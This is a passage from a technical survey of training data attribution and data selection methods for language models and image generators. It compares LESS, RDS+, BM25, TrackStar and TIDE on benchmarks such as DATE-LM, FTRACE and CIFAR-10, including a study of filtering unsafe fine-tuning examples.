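Selecting training data by similarity between hidden states did worse than selecting it at random. For one Bengali question, BM25 and hidden-state similarity both retrieved Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS retrieved an English example in which the answer had to come from a given passage, as in TyDiQA.

Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. Each selection then took less than a minute. The warm-up in the first step is essential. Without it, using gradients from the original model, the three scores averaged 46.2, compared with 49.3 for the full method and 46.0 for random selection.

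### RDS+ and the case for hidden states

A year later, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found that hidden states beat LESS. Their score, RDS+, averages the last-layer hidden states $h_i$ over all $L$ tokens of an example, with weights that grow with position:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}.$$

The model processes text from left to right, so the hidden states of later tokens reflect more of the text, and RDS+ gives them more weight. RDS+ then compares examples by cosine similarity. To build the training set, Ivison and colleagues cycle through the target examples, adding the most similar unused candidate for each one.

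The study selected training data from the unfiltered source material of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuning dataset. It tested both the full pool of 5.8 million examples and a random sample of 200,000. In both cases, it selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and trained Llama 2 7B on them.

| Average score over seven tasks | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
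| General-purpose embedding (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

LESS was not run on the large pool because computing gradients for 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints would have taken too much compute. RDS+ improved by four points when it selected from the larger pool, so being able to search the whole pool may matter more than the quality of the score.

RDS+'s lead over LESS on the small pool is uncertain because most of it comes from one task, writing Python functions. RDS+ scored 31.8 on that task and LESS scored 19.6, well below random selection. On the other six tasks, RDS+ leads by only about half a point. The programming test has 148 problems, and each method's score comes from a single training run.

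The weighted average doesn't explain the better results from hidden states either, since Ivison and colleagues still got 45.4 with the last token alone. One difference from the earlier experiment is the selection rule. LESS originally scored each candidate by its best match with any part of the target task and kept the highest-scoring ones, so candidates close to a few target examples could take up most of the places. Letting the target examples take turns selecting candidates prevents this.

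Hidden states take less computation than gradients, but still a substantial amount. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ operations per token for a forward pass and $6N$ for a training step. By their formulas, scoring a pool with LESS takes 4.5 times as much computation as with RDS+. The ratio may be nearer nine, since the RDS+ formula seems to include two forward passes where one would be enough. Selecting 10,000 examples from 5.8 million with RDS+ still takes about 190 times as much computation as training on those 10,000. At equal total compute, RDS+ beat random selection only when it selected roughly 326,000 examples or more.

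A single set of 326,000 examples, selected with RDS+ for all seven tasks, gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the mixture people put together for Tülu 2 and 50.8 for the entire pool. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* has since improved on RDS+ by compressing the hidden states.

 The compressed version, published in 2026, beat RDS+ by 1.36 points when selecting 70,000 examples from 2 million and by 1.54 when selecting 100,000.

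### What the selected data says about influence

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared LESS, RDS+ and a general-purpose embedding under the same selection rule. With each method, they sorted about 198,000 candidates by closeness to the target examples, divided them into ten bands, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. With the other two, closeness and loss were weakly related. On BBH, the band that RDS+ placed farthest away gave the lowest loss.

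This agrees with the retraining test on small language models, where LESS predicted losses much better than ordinary embeddings. But a lower loss on the target examples didn't reliably mean a better model. Training on the embedding's nearest band gave better results than training on LESS's nearest band on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Xia and colleagues had warned that loss is only loosely related to accuracy when a model has to write long answers.

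Nayak and colleagues also trained on 500 to 10,000 examples chosen from the whole pool. LESS did best on three of the five tasks and RDS+ did best on school mathematics, but random subsets often caught up as the number of examples grew. On Dolci Instruct, a newer pool, RDS+ and the embedding matched or beat LESS. They also confirmed that LESS's original selection rule usually does worse than taking turns.

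In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
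| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

Both gradient scores did slightly worse than random selection on every task. However, the three random sets differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so only the larger gaps are informative. Jiao and colleagues also ran LESS with one checkpoint to save computation, a change that had lowered its average score by 1.5 points in the original LESS experiments.

A score can select good training data without describing the model being trained. Ivison and colleagues tested RDS+ with every combination of eight models for selecting data and eight models to train on it. The trained models scored 61.9 on average with data chosen by Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 62.4 with data chosen by Llama 2 70B. Using the same model for selection and training brought no clear benefit, and they conclude that RDS+ finds examples that are good in general. LESS also transfers between models, since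 gradients from a Pythia model with 14 million parameters picked useful data for much larger models. As with AirRep, a selection that works for many models is weak evidence of which examples shaped a particular model, which may never have trained on the selected data.

### Pretraining data

For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues started from two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, saved after 10,000 and 30,000 steps of training on web text. They selected 100,000 of a million further documents, trained for another 200 steps and averaged the results of seven tests. The target examples came from LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model must guess. To keep the selections varied, they added random noise to every method's scores and tuned the amount.

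| Selection | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| RepSim | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Grad-Cos | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| Classifier of educational value | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

A different random seed changes these averages by up to 0.1, so BM25, RepSim and Grad-Cos are tied. The classifier, which rates how educational a document is, did best at 30,000 steps, even though it uses neither the target examples nor the model being trained.

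A more accurate influence estimate would hardly have helped. Jiao and colleagues also selected documents by measuring influence directly: they trained the model for one step on a document and recorded how its performance on LAMBADA changed. This method reached 50.36 at 30,000 steps, only 0.1 above BM25. The problem is probably the use of LAMBADA as the target, because a document that helps the model guess the last words of LAMBADA's passages may not help it answer science questions.

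### Toxic examples and safe refusals

Similarity had already done well at ranking a harmful example first in small fine-tuning sets. DATE-LM makes the search harder by mixing 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chats. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the mixture and used 10 to 30 other unsafe examples as queries. They did this separately for unsafe text from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench.

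In the first version of the test, a method can succeed by recognising dangerous subjects, since hardly any of the ordinary chats touch on them. As a control, the second version adds 66 to 121 safe refusals, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. These resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style, but developers include them to make a model safer, so a filter should leave them in. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the three sources. A random ranking would score about 0.01.

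| Without refusals / with refusals | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.563 / 0.328 | 0.552 / 0.304 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | – |

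WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, scores 0.827 without refusals and 0.817 with them. On the largest model, RepSim scores far higher than WildGuard without refusals but far lower with them. Among the attribution methods, RepSim still has the highest average on both Llama models, and LESS still has the highest on Pythia.

Some individual results run opposite to the averages. On XSTest-response with the 8-billion-parameter model, RepSim fell from 0.999 to 0.638 when the refusals were added, while LESS rose from 0.615 to 0.744 and Grad-Cos from 0.603 to 0.703. A score can rise on a harder test because the models presumably differ too, since they were trained on different data.

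Gradient scores handle refusals worse than they should. Training on a refusal should make a model less likely to comply with a similar request, so its gradient should point away from that of an unsafe answer. The results suggest that what the two texts share, such as their subject, often outweighs this difference. DataInf and EK-FAC, which also use curvature, did about as badly as Grad-Dot on the data with refusals. On Llama-3.2-1B they took 10 and 12 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for Grad-Dot, and Jiao and colleagues couldn't run either on the largest model.

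A method can find unsafe examples without finding the ones that made the model unsafe. To check for this, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 highest-ranked examples from the data without refusals and retrained the model. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then gave answers that a GPT-4o judge rated maximally harmful.

| Most harmful answers (%) | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
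|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Top 30 by RepSim removed | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Top 30 by WildGuard removed | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Top 30 by LESS removed | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Trained on ordinary chats only | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

RepSim identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly and LESS much less reliably, yet removing the examples LESS chose helped more. The individual numbers are noisy, since they seem to come from only 10 to 30 prompts with five answers each. On ToxicChat, for instance, removing 30 examples appears to work better than never training on unsafe data. But LESS gave the lowest rate in all nine combinations of three models and three sources, which is harder to attribute to chance.

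The results also depend on the choice of query. The queries above were unsafe answers taken from the datasets. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe answers written by the fine-tuned Pythia-1B, the gradient scores on XSTest-response and JailbreakBench fell to between 0.002 and 0.007, no better than chance. This is a problem for anyone investigating a model's behaviour, who has to start from what the model wrote. Someone cleaning a dataset can instead supply good examples of what to look for.

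### Finding the sentences that state a fact

Fact tracing takes a statement such as "Carleton College is in the USA" as a query and looks for the training text behind it. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for this, FTRACE, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with one name blanked out. They kept only queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and they counted a training sentence as a correct result if it states the fact.

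The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, averaged over all queries. It is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BM25 scored 0.78, similarity between the model's representations 0.64, and TracIn 0.49, or 0.62 with checkpoints from the original pretraining. The model-based methods scored lower than BM25 even though their task was easier, because they ranked only a few hundred candidates that always included the correct ones.

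Akyürek and colleagues thought BM25 might have an unfair advantage for two reasons. The queries shared many words with the sentences that stated the facts, and mT5 may have already partly learned some of the facts, which would leave little signal in the gradients. So they made a second dataset of invented facts about invented entities. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation had several wordings. On this dataset, TracIn scored 1.00, representation similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.88. Of the first ten results, 52% were correct for BM25 and over 97% for each of the other two methods.

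*FASTTRACK* (2024) reports the same weakness in BM25, whose precision and recall both fell sharply after paraphrasing. It also shows that wording affects TracIn, which missed supporting examples that phrased the question differently and tended to retrieve sentences with the same missing word.

DATE-LM breaks the overlap by altering the facts. Jiao and colleagues chose 20 answers and replaced each with a specific wrong one, such as "Italy" with "Canada", in half of its training examples. After training on examples such as the claim that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada, a model might also say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The correct results for that query are the training examples with the same substitution. The table shows the share of correct examples that each method ranked in its top 50, both on this test and on the older FTRACE data.

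| FTRACE / altered facts | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 / 0.305 | 0.858 / 0.236 | 0.866 / 0.313 |
| RepSim | 0.120 / 0.376 | 0.450 / 0.552 | 0.370 / 0.625 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.113 / 0.466 | 0.049 / 0.465 | 0.013 / 0.226 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.226 / 0.493 | 0.129 / 0.584 | 0.257 / 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.174 / 0.500 | 0.165 / 0.573 | 0.036 / 0.491 |
| DataInf | 0.116 / 0.472 | 0.049 / 0.475 | – |
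| EK-FAC | 0.132 / 0.465 | 0.087 / 0.485 | – |

BM25 ranks first by a wide margin on FTRACE, but on altered facts it ranks last on both small models and beats only Grad-Dot on the large one. RepSim ranks second to BM25 on FTRACE with both Llama models. On altered facts, it scores slightly below Grad-Cos on Llama-3.2-1B and ties with it on the 8-billion-parameter model.

The altered facts make the comparison fairer to gradient-based methods, but they also change the task. A sentence about cheese counts as correct for a query about where Ferrero died only because the two share a wrong answer, and about 60 other training examples count for the same reason. This is close to the identical class test, with "Canada instead of Italy" as the class. Akyürek and colleagues had included a baseline that returned random examples with the right answer, and the same check would have been useful here.

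### Stating a fact and changing the output

The deletion experiment with TRAK and BM25 suggested that the sentences stating a fact aren't always the ones that most affect the output. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured separately whether a passage states a fact and how much it affects the output of an 8-billion-parameter model. They searched all 365 million passages of the model's pretraining data, the 160-billion-token web corpus C4, for the sources of 5,415 facts.

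The gradient method TrackStar divides each entry of a passage's gradient by its typical size, as Adam does, and projects the result onto 65,536 random directions. It then applies an approximate inverse Hessian and compares passages by cosine similarity. The Hessian estimate is partly based on the queries' gradients, which reduces the weight of features that all the queries share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes.

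Chang and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether a passage states the fact. They used a tail-patch test to see whether the passage changes the output, recording how much one more training step on it raised the probability of the answer. They also ran both tests on T-REx, a dataset of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with known facts.

| Method | T-REx: states the fact (MRR) | T-REx: rise in probability (points) | C4: states the fact (MRR) | C4: rise in probability (points) |
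|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko text embedding | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.71 | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding a C4 passage that states the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much. Sentences known to state the fact (bottom row) also raised it less than TrackStar's passages did, so a perfect search for statements of the fact would still miss much of the influence. Normalisation was again essential, because without it the gradient score on C4 had an MRR of 0.003 and its passages raised the probability by only 0.04 points.

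For facts that appear moderately often in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages state the fact, and another 40% at least partly match one of the names in it. Some passages that don't state the fact support it indirectly. For a question about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have based its answer on the name. Other results are irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement returned for a question about the city where Cadillac began.

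The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, because a gradient product estimates the effect of one more training step. The test also measures how much the finished model can still learn from a passage, not how much it learned from that passage during pretraining. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early on, that sentence may have a small gradient by the end, and training on it again may have little effect. Part of the gap in the table may therefore reflect facts that the model had already learned from the sentences that state them.

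Deleting examples and retraining the model avoids that objection, and the gap remains. On the FTRACE data, Jiao and colleagues removed the ten examples each method ranked highest and retrained Llama-3.1-8B. The model then got 39% of the facts right without BM25's choices, 40% without RepSim's and 29% without LESS's. Yet BM25 had placed 87% of the supporting sentences in its top 50, while LESS had placed only 4%.

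Grad-Cos and RepSim retrieved the correct examples for the altered facts equally well with the same model. After Jiao and colleagues removed RepSim's top ten examples for each answer, the model still gave the altered answer 20% of the time, compared with only 1% after they removed Grad-Cos's top ten. They don't report the effect of removing random examples. The rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because they kept only queries to which the first model always gave the altered answer, but that can't explain the difference between the two methods.

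Gradient methods may also improve at fact tracing. Yu and colleagues found that repeated statements and distracting passages make attribution worse, and that much of this effect comes from adding up scores over a whole document. When they counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points on their invented facts. A separate change to the loss used to compute the gradients improved the results of retraining on the FTRACE data by up to 4.9 times.

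## Image classifiers and image generators

Park and colleagues trained a small classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs in about half a minute. At that speed, researchers can retrain thousands of times and count how many training images they must remove before a prediction changes. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, used this count to compare similarity search with two methods that require many trained models. Similarity search did surprisingly well on this measure, although it is bad at predicting the results of training on random subsets.

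### Removing the support for a prediction

Singla and colleagues compared images using a separate network instead of the classifier's own representations. They trained this network on CIFAR-10 with MoCo, a self-supervised method that ignores labels and teaches the network to give two altered copies of one image similar vectors. For each test image, they ranked only the training images of the same class. They replaced plain distance with an exemplar SVM, a linear boundary that separates the test image's vector from the vectors of all training images in its class. Ranking images by their position relative to this boundary gives most weight to whatever makes the test image unusual within its class.

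The comparison methods were TRAK and datamodels. Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. To fit a datamodel, researchers train many classifiers on random halves of the data, then use linear regression to predict a classifier's output on a test image based on which training images it was trained on. The regression coefficients are the attribution scores. The original work used 300,000 classifiers.

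For each of 100 test images, Singla and colleagues looked for the fewest top-ranked training images they could remove to make retrained classifiers misclassify the test image on average. They removed at most 1,280 images and trained five classifiers for each number they tried. In a second test, they kept the top-ranked images but relabeled them as the most likely wrong class for the test image. Each test took 3,500 retrainings per method.

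| CIFAR-10 | Models trained | Flipped by removing under 500 (%) | Flipped by removing up to 1,280 (%) | Flipped by mislabelling under 30 (%) | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 23 | 55 | 47 | 0.08 |
| TRAK | 20 | 16 | 28 | – | 0.15 |
| TRAK | 100 | – | – | 20 | 0.22 |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23 | 31 | – | 0.24 |
| Datamodels | 300,000 | – | – | 50 | 0.56 |

Singla and colleagues show the missing values only as curves, in which datamodels from 300,000 classifiers do better than similarity on removal. Compared with datamodels from 50,000 classifiers, similarity needed fewer removals for 16 of the 100 images and the same number for 44. The ties probably include images whose classification neither method could flip.

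Similarity comes closest to the best method when labels are changed, probably because the residuals it ignores then vary less. Ordinary training images have residuals of different sizes, but every relabelled image has a large one because its new label disagrees with the model's prediction. The remaining differences in influence between images come mostly from similarity and curvature. The large residuals would also explain why mislabelling 30 images can have the same effect as removing hundreds.

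Counting only the number of models trained understates how much compute similarity required. The MoCo network trained for 800 epochs and each classifier for 24, so in epochs alone, training the network was equivalent to training about 33 classifiers. That is still far fewer than 300,000, but more than TRAK's 20. Similarity has a clearer advantage in storage, since TRAK's projected gradients can take over 80 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. Singla and colleagues also got good results from encoders that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, which removes the need to train a new network.

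One study used the similarity between images, as measured by an encoder, to attribute the predictions of ImageNet classifiers to training images. Removing fewer than 130 training images flipped the prediction for 16 of 30 test images, and removing fewer than 16 was enough for 4 of them. TRAK, a gradient-based method, required 160 gigabytes with four models and did much worse. Each of these results rests on one retrained model per removal size, so some of the flips may be due to chance.

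When Singla and colleagues ranked images from all classes instead of just one, the removals flipped far fewer predictions. But when the ranking is restricted to one class, 1,280 removals take away about a quarter of that class. As in the deletion tests on BERT, removing random examples of the class would have been a useful control.

The MoCo vectors also worked better than vectors from a classifier trained with labels. A self-supervised network has to tell images of the same class apart, which a classifier doesn't need to do. Grad-Cos, computed from the classifier, ranked between the two overall. But it found more of the predictions that removing fewer than 200 training images could flip, so gradients were better at identifying the small groups of images that the most fragile predictions depended on.

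The rankings also transferred to a different classifier, MobileNetV2. There, similarity did better than TRAK scores from 100 models or datamodel scores from 50,000, both computed for the original architecture. Datamodels from 300,000 classifiers still did best. Much of what determines a prediction therefore seems to come from the data and to be shared by both architectures. The similarity ranking can't show what is specific to one architecture because, like AirRep's scores, it doesn't depend on the classifier.

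### Why random subsets give a different verdict

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the LDS on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They trained classifiers on 100 random halves of the data and averaged the outputs of several training runs for each half. Their similarity baseline uses the classifier's own representations.

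| LDS on FashionMNIST | Scores from one model | Scores averaged over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Source | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Averaging over ten models improves TRAK and the influence function considerably but barely improves similarity. Randomness in a single model's representations therefore does not limit similarity's performance.

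Source, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, estimates how a change in one example's weight would have carried through the steps of training. Doing this exactly would mean storing every step. They instead divide training into a few segments and treat the gradients and curvature as constant within each. For a single segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the method multiplies the part of a training gradient that lies along a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by

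$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

If $\eta K\sigma$ is large, training has had time to converge in that direction, and the factor is close to $1/\sigma$, as in an influence function. If $\eta K\sigma$ is small, the factor is close to $\eta K$, which is the same for all such directions, as in Grad-Dot. With $\eta K = 100$, a direction of curvature 0.001 gets a factor of 95, where the exact inverse would give 1,000. Source avoids giving too much weight to directions in which training has made little progress. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function.

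Park and colleagues also included a similarity baseline when they introduced TRAK. They took the dot product of last-layer representations and made it negative when the labels differed. Cosine similarity did about as well, and they conclude that neither gives meaningful predictions of a retrained model's output. TracIn and a last-layer influence function also did poorly on CIFAR-10, with LDS values of 0.056 and 0.037, compared with 0.271 for TRAK with 20 models. Singla and colleagues report only 0.15 for TRAK with the same number of models, so LDS values from different papers aren't comparable.

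Removal and random subsets can disagree because removing the top-ranked images adds up their effects, while in a random half of the data most effects cancel out. Suppose 100 of 50,000 training images each raise the output for a test image by 1, and each of the others raises or lowers it by 0.1. Removing the 100 supporters lowers the output by 100. Between random halves, the output varies with a standard deviation of only

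$$\tfrac12\sqrt{100\times 1^2 + 49{,}900\times 0.1^2} \approx 12,$$

and most of this variation comes from the 49,900 images with small effects.

Now take a method that gives each of the 100 supporters a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0.5 or −0.5 at random. It passes the removal test perfectly. But its predictions for random halves add up thousands of meaningless scores, and their correlation with the actual outputs is

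$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{(100+49{,}900\times 0.1^2)\,(100+49{,}900\times 0.5^2)}} \approx 0.04.$$

Setting the meaningless scores to zero would raise the correlation to 0.41 without changing the top 100.

To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), Singla and colleagues scored images by the inverse of their distance, made the score negative if the labels differed, and set all but the top 5% to zero. The LDS was still only 0.08, so noise from low-ranked images can't fully explain the low score. Datamodels have a natural advantage on this measure because they are fitted to the results of training on random subsets.

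Similarity doesn't always do well in removal tests either. Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that places images and their captions in a shared vector space, on about 100,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. For each of 100 test photographs, they removed 400 training examples, retrained ten times, and measured how much the similarity between the photograph and its caption fell. It fell by 0.36 when they chose the examples with TRAK and by 0.11 when they chose nearest neighbours in CLIP's own space, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity across all pairs.

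In one case, the nearest neighbour of a test photograph had a negative TRAK score. CLIP's training objective may explain this. It pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch, so a near-identical photograph with a different caption can work against the pairing the model should learn.

### Generators fine-tuned on a known picture

Retraining is much less practical for large text-to-image models. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) avoided retraining by constructing cases with a known answer. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, on one new picture or a small set of pictures, which took about six minutes. They then used the resulting model to generate images of the new object or in the new style. The added pictures, called exemplars, must have affected these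 images, so a good attribution method should rank them above random pictures from the generator's original training data.

Wang and colleagues made over 18,000 such models and more than 4 million images. About 7,000 of the models learned a single object from one photograph, and the others learned a style from an average of seven pictures. Prompts for a cat, for example, described it in new situations or as a watercolour or a tattoo.

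CLIP and DINO, a self-supervised image encoder, ranked the exemplars well above chance. Both did better after Wang and colleagues trained linear layers on top of them to bring each generated image closer to its exemplar than to other pictures. The improvement carried over to models fine-tuned on 100 to 1,000 unrelated pictures.

The test favours similarity because its prompts ask for the exemplar's object or style, so the output should resemble it. Wang and colleagues also discarded object categories for which the fine-tuned models failed to reproduce the exemplar faithfully, which removed many cases where a picture affected the model without leaving a visible resemblance. The ground truth is also incomplete, as they acknowledge. The test counts only the cat picture added at the end as correct, though a generated cat also depends on the thousands of cats in the original training data.

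### Regenerating a picture after retraining

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* defines influence more strictly. The most influential pictures are those whose removal from the training data would make a retrained model fail to reproduce the output. Because searching for them by retraining is infeasible, the paper instead makes the model unlearn the generated image by raising the loss on it, while trying to preserve unrelated concepts. MUCS, a recent method of this kind, then checks how the loss on each training picture has changed. Every generated image requires a separate fine-tuning run and a pass over the training data.

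Gradient methods need adapting too. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, so a gradient depends on how much noise has been added to the picture. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* reports that theoretically unjustified choices far outperformed earlier methods on both LDS and retraining. Its method, D-TRAK, replaces the training loss with the squared length of the network's output. DAS, another projected-gradient method, returns to the training loss but normalises the gradients.

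In September 2026, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* compared all these methods by retraining small diffusion models. The test relies on the unexpected finding that a model retrained without some randomly chosen training pictures generates almost the same image as the original model when both start from the same noise. Removing pictures that influenced the image should change it more.

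For each of six runs, the researchers generated 20 images and, for each image, took the top 2% of training pictures in each method's ranking. They removed all of these pictures together, retrained from scratch and regenerated the images. They measured the new images' similarity to the originals in four ways and compared it with the similarity after random removal. A value of 0.5 in the first three columns means the method did no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation.

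| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO | Preparation for CIFAR-10 | Work per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 | 98 seconds | One encoder pass |
| DINO cosine | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 | 18 seconds | One encoder pass |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 | – | Gradients for that image |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 18.1 hours | Gradients for that image |
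| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 | None | Fine-tuning and a pass over the training data |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 | 1.7 hours | Gradients for the training data, shared among images |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 | 3.8 hours | 32 forward passes |

TID and TIDE are the paper's own methods. On CIFAR-10 and the paintings of ArtBench-10, CLIP and DINO did only slightly better than random removal. Their lists for different images overlapped more than most other methods' lists did, so they usually removed fewer pictures in total, which put them at a disadvantage. But on CIFAR-10, DINO and DAS removed almost the same number, about 13,700 of 50,000, and DAS still did much better.

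On MS-COCO, by contrast, DINO matches DAS and MUCS within the margin of error, although it needs only one encoder pass per image. This is probably because 2% of MS-COCO is over 2,300 pictures, enough to include most photographs of a subject such as skateboarding, and removing them would change what the model can draw. The separate measures of similarity fit this explanation. Removals by DINO and CLIP had the largest effects on subject matter, measured with CLIP's vectors, at 0.811 and 0.799, compared with 0.788 for TID, but TID had a larger effect than DINO on pixel structure, at 0.773 compared with 0.683.

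### Turning gradient scores into embeddings

TID asks how far removing a training picture would change the network's denoising around the generated image. For most training pictures that change would be tiny, so a first-order approximation gives the score

$$\text{TID}(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(z_{\text{test}})^\top G^{-1} g(z)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs, $G$ is an approximate curvature matrix, and the average runs over several noise levels. Because of the square, the score measures the size of an effect but not its direction.

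Adding different noise to the two pictures, instead of the same noise, lowered the average result on CIFAR-10 by 9.2%. Switching to the gradient of the usual training loss lowered it by 9.3%, and leaving the gradients unnormalised lowered it by 6.2%. Including the residual and leverage changed the result by less than 1%. A generator's residual, unlike a classifier's, adds no information about an example's label to the score.

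With 32 noise levels, TID has to recompute 1.6 million gradients on CIFAR-10 for each batch of generated images, because storing them would take about a petabyte. TIDE avoids this by learning to imitate TID's rankings. It combines the generator's internal activations into a vector of 768 numbers and compares vectors by cosine similarity. The researchers train it on batches of pictures, computing the TID scores as they go, and give most weight to getting the top of each ranking right. Its rankings of training pictures for newly generated images correlate with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89.

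Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, had already trained an embedding to imitate an unlearning method. Collecting training examples for the embedding took longer because each ranking required a separate unlearning run.

TIDE attributes an image in milliseconds, faster than the generator can make it and 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than TID. Like the text encoder AirRep, it uses representation similarity, and it matches or nearly matches MUCS on all three datasets. It also beats CLIP and DINO, but unlike them it both uses the generator's own activations and was trained for attribution, so the table can't be used to tell which difference explains its advantage. Each new generator or dataset needs its own TIDE, which took 3.8 to 10 hours to prepare for these models of about 100 million parameters and images at most 64 pixels wide.

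## How far similarity rankings and influence rankings agree

Two methods can do equally well on a task while ranking quite different training examples first. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the rankings themselves in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They counted how many documents two rankings had in common, one from BM25, which only matches words, and one from influence functions computed with EK-FAC.

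They used six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model completed 100 short openings, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually", and each query consisted of an opening and the model's completion. For every query, they ranked the same 100,000 documents, drawn at random from the public web corpus DCLM and cut to 300 tokens. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma haven't published their training data, so these models may never have trained on the documents, and their influence scores estimate what training on a document would do.

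### The two scores

BM25 adds up a contribution from each word $w$ that the query $q$ shares with the document $d$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_w n_w(q)\,\text{IDF}_w\,\frac{n_w(d)}{n_w(d) + k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar D\big)}.$$

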